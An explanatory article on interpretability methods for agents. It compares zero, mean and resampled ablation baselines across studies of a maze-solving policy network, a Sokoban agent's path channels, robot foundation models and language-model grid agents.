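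The donor maze has different walls, so the 11% comes from everything in these channels except the cheese's location, plus any harm from combining activations from two mazes. The 40% includes these effects and the effect of a false cheese location. The difference of 29 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of how much the location matters than the 40% alone.

A single set of unmatched donors would have hidden this. If 5% of random donors had the cheese in the right place, the action would have changed in about 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 40 = 38.6% of cases. A reader might then have attributed the whole 38.6% to the goal.

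Even a perfect goal signal would score below 100% on the measure that gave 40%. The donor's cheese may lie in the same direction as the real cheese, in which case the action would not change. The mouse also ignores the cheese in some mazes.

In a second version with a control, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes, and repeated the test on 11 other channels.

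| Channels replaced | Donor has cheese in the same place | Donor has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

By this measure, 70% of the effect of random donors remains when the cheese's location matches. The average covers many squares where the cheese's location probably makes little difference to the best move, so it dilutes the effect seen at decision squares. The control is still useful, because moving the donor's cheese adds 0.38 points for the cheese channels and nothing for the others. The researchers thought the numbers were somewhat weak for channels that supposedly depend only on the cheese's location, but noted that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind.

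### Zeroing a channel, hiding the cheese and writing in a new location

Neither the paper nor the researchers' earlier blog post reports zeroing or mean-ablating all 11 channels. The post describes several informal tests of one, channel 55, which is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that zeroing this channel in dozens of mazes reliably but only subtly reduced the network's tendency to head for the cheese, with no other visible effect on behaviour.

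Zero happens to be a reasonable "absent" value here because the next block of the network begins by replacing negative values with zero. Suppose the channel is 4 at the cheese and −0.2 everywhere else. After that first step, a zeroed channel is identical to the channel for a map with no cheese. Replacing each square's value with its mean can have the same effect. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, each mean is (4 − 99 × 0.2)/100, or about −0.16, which the block also turns into zero.

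A second route carries the negative values around that block, so setting the channel to zero and setting it to its mean could still have different effects. To test whether the negative values matter, Turner and colleagues replaced the whole channel with a smooth negative background and one positive spot. The mouse followed the spot about as well as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. This suggests that the exact pattern of negative values has little effect on the mouse's behaviour.

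Mean ablation is riskier if the mean comes from mazes like those in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a version of the network with the cheese always in the top-right 3 × 3 squares. With the same illustrative values, each of those nine squares would have a mean of (4 − 8 × 0.2)/9, or about 0.27. Mean ablation would then put a weak cheese signal across the whole corner. An experimenter testing whether the mouse defaults to the corner when it loses track of the cheese might see it go there because of this signal. In another version the cheese was always in the top-right square, so the mean would equal the normal signal and mean ablation would change nothing on training mazes.

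The researchers tested the absence of the cheese more directly with a "cheese vector", which is the network's activations on a maze with the cheese minus its activations without it, with the mouse at the start. Subtracting this vector at the starting square gives exactly the activations of the cheese-free maze. They kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved, although the match is then only approximate. Across 100 mazes, this made moves towards the cheese much less likely at decision squares. In some mazes, but not all, the mouse behaved just as if the cheese had vanished. Adding random numbers of similar size made the behaviour incoherent, so the result depends on the direction of the change and not just its size.

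The cheese vector test covers all 128 channels, the resampling test covers 11, and the zeroing test covers only channel 55. Other channels still carried the cheese's location when channel 55 was zero, so the modest effect of zeroing it cannot show that zero is a weaker baseline than the cheese-free activation.

Every maze has a top-right corner, so a maze without one can't serve as a baseline the way a maze without cheese can. Mini and colleagues instead compared each maze with an altered version in which the mouse could reach a point further up and to the right. Adding the resulting difference in activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. That failure is weak evidence against a corner goal, because any such goal would have been active in both mazes.

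To write a new location into the network, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. Resampling had shown that the action depends on the donor's cheese location, but it replaced 11 whole grids at once. The edit shows that a single positive value can be enough to redirect the mouse, and the position of that value predicts where the mouse should go.

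Setting channel 55 to +5.5 does not show that the channel is necessary, or that +5.5 is a normal value for it. The researchers tuned that value by hand on one maze. They also measured the geometric mean of the probabilities of the mouse's moves along the direct path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they wrote +1.0 into all 11 channels. If every move in a ten-move path had these probabilities, the chance of completing it without a detour would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels are not the only ones that carry the cheese's location.

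### Clearing the memory of a Sokoban agent

The maze agent has no memory, so its channels hold only information derived from the current image. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that carries plans from one move to the next. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network's hidden state, which serves as its memory, has 96 channels, each laid out as a map of the board.

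The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels, which hold the planned route of the agent or a box. In a channel for pushing right, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a planned route and erase it, letting the network try another. Zero has a meaning of its own because it lies between "planned" and "blocked", even though some channels use the opposite signs.

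To test the role of the negative values, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with positive values of the same size. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. This prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for channels that hold moves far in the future, and in 49% for channels that hold the next few moves.

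Changing the value from −0.8 to 0.8 removes the signal that a square is blocked and adds a false signal that the route continues there. Setting it to zero would only have removed the blocked signal. The test shows that the sign of the value matters, but it may overstate how often removing the blocked signal alone would save the plan.

The main ablation is more careful about adding false information. It works in three steps:

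1. Set the channel's stored value to zero.
2. Recompute the channel from the previous observation, with the other channels left intact.
3. Pass the recomputed value to the rest of the network.

The rest of the network therefore receives a value close to those it received in training, and never the zero itself. The channel loses the information it had accumulated over earlier moves. In the terms used earlier for distribution-matched replacements, the new value may depend on the board and the other channels, but not on the channel's own past.

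| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |

In the last row, clearing 37 path channels does about four times as much damage as clearing the 37 other channels, so the path channels' larger effect is not due only to their greater number. This comparison may understate their importance, because the 22 path channels left intact can help to rebuild the missing parts of the plan. The result is good evidence that the network keeps its long-range plans in the path channels.

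The other 37 channels also matter. Four of them hold the agent's next action in a form that the final layers use directly. Editing these four to indicate a different move caused the agent to make that move 99.7% of the time. Clearing their memory has little effect because the network recomputes the next action at every step.

The same applies to the goal. Eight of the 37 channels mostly mark the targets, and some of them also mark boxes or the agent. The targets are in view at every step, so the network can restore this information immediately. Someone using this ablation to find the agent's goal would give a low score to the channels that represent it.

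Zeroing the channels would have tested whether the network can play without them. The 37 non-path channels might then have looked as essential as the path channels, since the final layers would have lost the input they use to select a move. Zeroing a path channel would also have erased every plan and every sign of an obstacle in it, including those the network could have recomputed from the board.

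Replacing the channels with their means would have tested whether the network needs information about this particular level. As with token positions, the result would depend on whether the experimenter averaged over the whole board or separately for each square. The outer squares of every training level are walls, and only separate means could preserve a warning that appears there on every level. Separate means would also preserve some weak information about the routes boxes usually take.

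Taufeeque and colleagues did use mean ablation on whole parts of the network's recurrent state, replacing them with their means at the start of each move. The solve rate fell by 21% when they replaced the cell state, a second store of memory, and by 100% when they replaced the hidden state, which contains the 96 channels. The drop for the hidden state is much larger than the 57.6% drop from clearing the path channels, but the two figures don't compare baselines on the same units. The mean ablation covered all 96 channels, and it inserted an average where the other test let the network compute a new value.

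Solve rates also exaggerate small differences between baselines. If an ablation causes a fatal push on 1% of moves, a 50-move level fails about 39% of the time. At 2% of moves, it fails about 64% of the time. Two replacements that differ by one percentage point per move can therefore differ by about 25 points over a level.

### Separating the goal from its location

In a discussion of the maze agent, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only represent a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation must itself be made up of simple computations, including ones that pass on the cheese's location. Another researcher added that different cheese channels seem to trigger computations that favour the cheese under slightly different conditions. The resampling test cannot settle the question because it changes only the cheese's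 location, not the mouse's goal.

The distinction is easier to test in a robot that takes spoken or written instructions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studied three models that receive camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the apple". In each, a vision-language model processes these inputs, and a second network, the action expert, turns the result into movements. The researchers copied activations between scenes that differed in the requested object, the object positions, or both.

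Suppose the apple is on the left and the banana on the right in the original scene, and the robot is told to get the apple. It reaches left. Copying an activation from a donor scene should then have the following effects, depending on what the activation represents.

| Donor scene | Activation represents the requested object | Activation represents the target's location | Activation represents the layout of the scene |
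|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions, asks for the banana | Right | Right | Left |
| Positions swapped, asks for the apple | Left | Right | Right |
| Positions swapped, asks for the banana | Right | Left | Right |

With any one donor, two of the possibilities would give the same result, but the three donors together distinguish them. In the last row, the donor robot also reaches left, so comparing only the two original movements would show no difference. Yet the activation for the requested object makes the patched robot reach right.

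The experiments found information about the layout in the early image tokens, and information about the requested object at the noun in the instruction, in early to middle layers. Information about the target's location appeared in later layers, at other text tokens and, in one model, at image tokens too. Replacing activations with their mean over many scenes would blend these three kinds of information, and replacing them with zero would remove all three, so neither method could have separated them.

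The researchers also tested whether the robot can work without most of the connections to the action expert. To find the important ones, they measured how far a patch moved the arm towards the path it takes when the instruction names the other object. A score of 0 means the patch didn't move the arm towards that path, and 1 means it moved the arm all the way there. In the MolmoBot model, patching the connection at layer 24 alone scored over 0.5, and patching three neighbouring layers scored close to 0.7. Patching most other layers individually had little effect.

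The researchers then deleted 33 of MolmoBot's 36 connections and trained the smaller model. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they kept only one connection and briefly trained the model further, it succeeded in 44.5% of trials with layer 24 connected and 17.8% with layer 12 connected. So the swaps correctly predicted which connections a retrained robot didn't need.

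This is the closest these agent studies come to testing the same units with both a swap and removal. But retraining lets the remaining connections compensate for the missing ones and removes much of the harm from a missing offset, so the agreement does not show that zeroing the other 33 connections in the original robot would have been harmless.

### Language model agents

An agent built on a language model usually has its goal in the prompt, where many tokens and layers can copy it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid written out as text. For each test, they made a second grid with either the agent or the goal moved, so that no action was optimal in both. They kept only pairs where the model chose an optimal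 action each time.

They then copied activations from one run to the other at one of three layers. The patches covered the whole grid, only the changed squares, or the tokens just before or after the model's reasoning. The chosen action did not change in any of 456 runs. It did change when they patched all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same action, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

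Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single tested layer holds the information that determines the action. Conflicting information within the model could contribute to the same result. By the time the experimenter patches the grid's tokens at layer 15, later tokens may already have copied facts about the original grid from earlier layers. The model then holds two versions of the goal's location and may act on the original one. Patching every layer avoids this conflict, but doing so across the whole grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so it shows that the grid matters without identifying which units carry the goal.

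The same study includes an object that could provide a true "absent" state. Some grids contain a key but no door, so the key is useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The researchers also built pairs of grids that were identical except for a useless key on one of two equally short paths. They compared only the model's behaviour on these pairs, but the grid without the key would be a natural donor for switching off the key's influence while leaving the real goal in place.

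A decision can also survive an ablation in the model's written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model on a grid with a key and a locked door. When they transplanted reasoning text from another decision and forced the model to answer at once, its action followed the transplanted text. Editing activations during the reasoning gave only limited control, although a simple classifier applied to the activations before reasoning identified with 100% accuracy whether the agent held the key.

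The timing of an ablation may also matter. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and measured which action the model favoured. In the median decision, the favoured action stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. An ablation after that point has to change a settled preference while the earlier text is still available to the model. The preference usually settled hundreds of tokens before the model stated its choice, so the text alone does not explain why the preference holds. The unit may therefore have helped form the decision even if ablating it late in the reasoning has only a weak effect.

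### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared zero, mean and resampled values on the same units of an agent. The case that the choice matters for agents therefore rests on the designs described here and on comparisons in language models, which have given mixed results. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared zero and the mean in convolutional networks like the maze agent's, but those networks classified images rather than pursuing a goal.

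The maze agent would suit a direct test. A researcher could replace the values of the 11 cheese channels in turn with zero, their mean, their values from the same maze without cheese, and their values from the same maze with the cheese moved. The test should record where the mouse goes, not just whether it reaches the cheese. The mouse could miss the cheese because it wanders, heads for the corner or walks to a false location, but only in the last case would it be following the goal that the experimenter inserted.

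Setting channel 55 to zero should give similar results to setting it to its cheese-free values, since the next block turns the channel's negative values into zero anyway. A goal unit whose activation stays far from zero even when the maze has no cheese would be more informative. If zeroing that unit made the mouse wander, but setting it to its cheese-free value sent the mouse to the corner, the wandering would be damage from removing the unit's baseline activation. The trip to the corner would be the better evidence of what the agent does without its goal.
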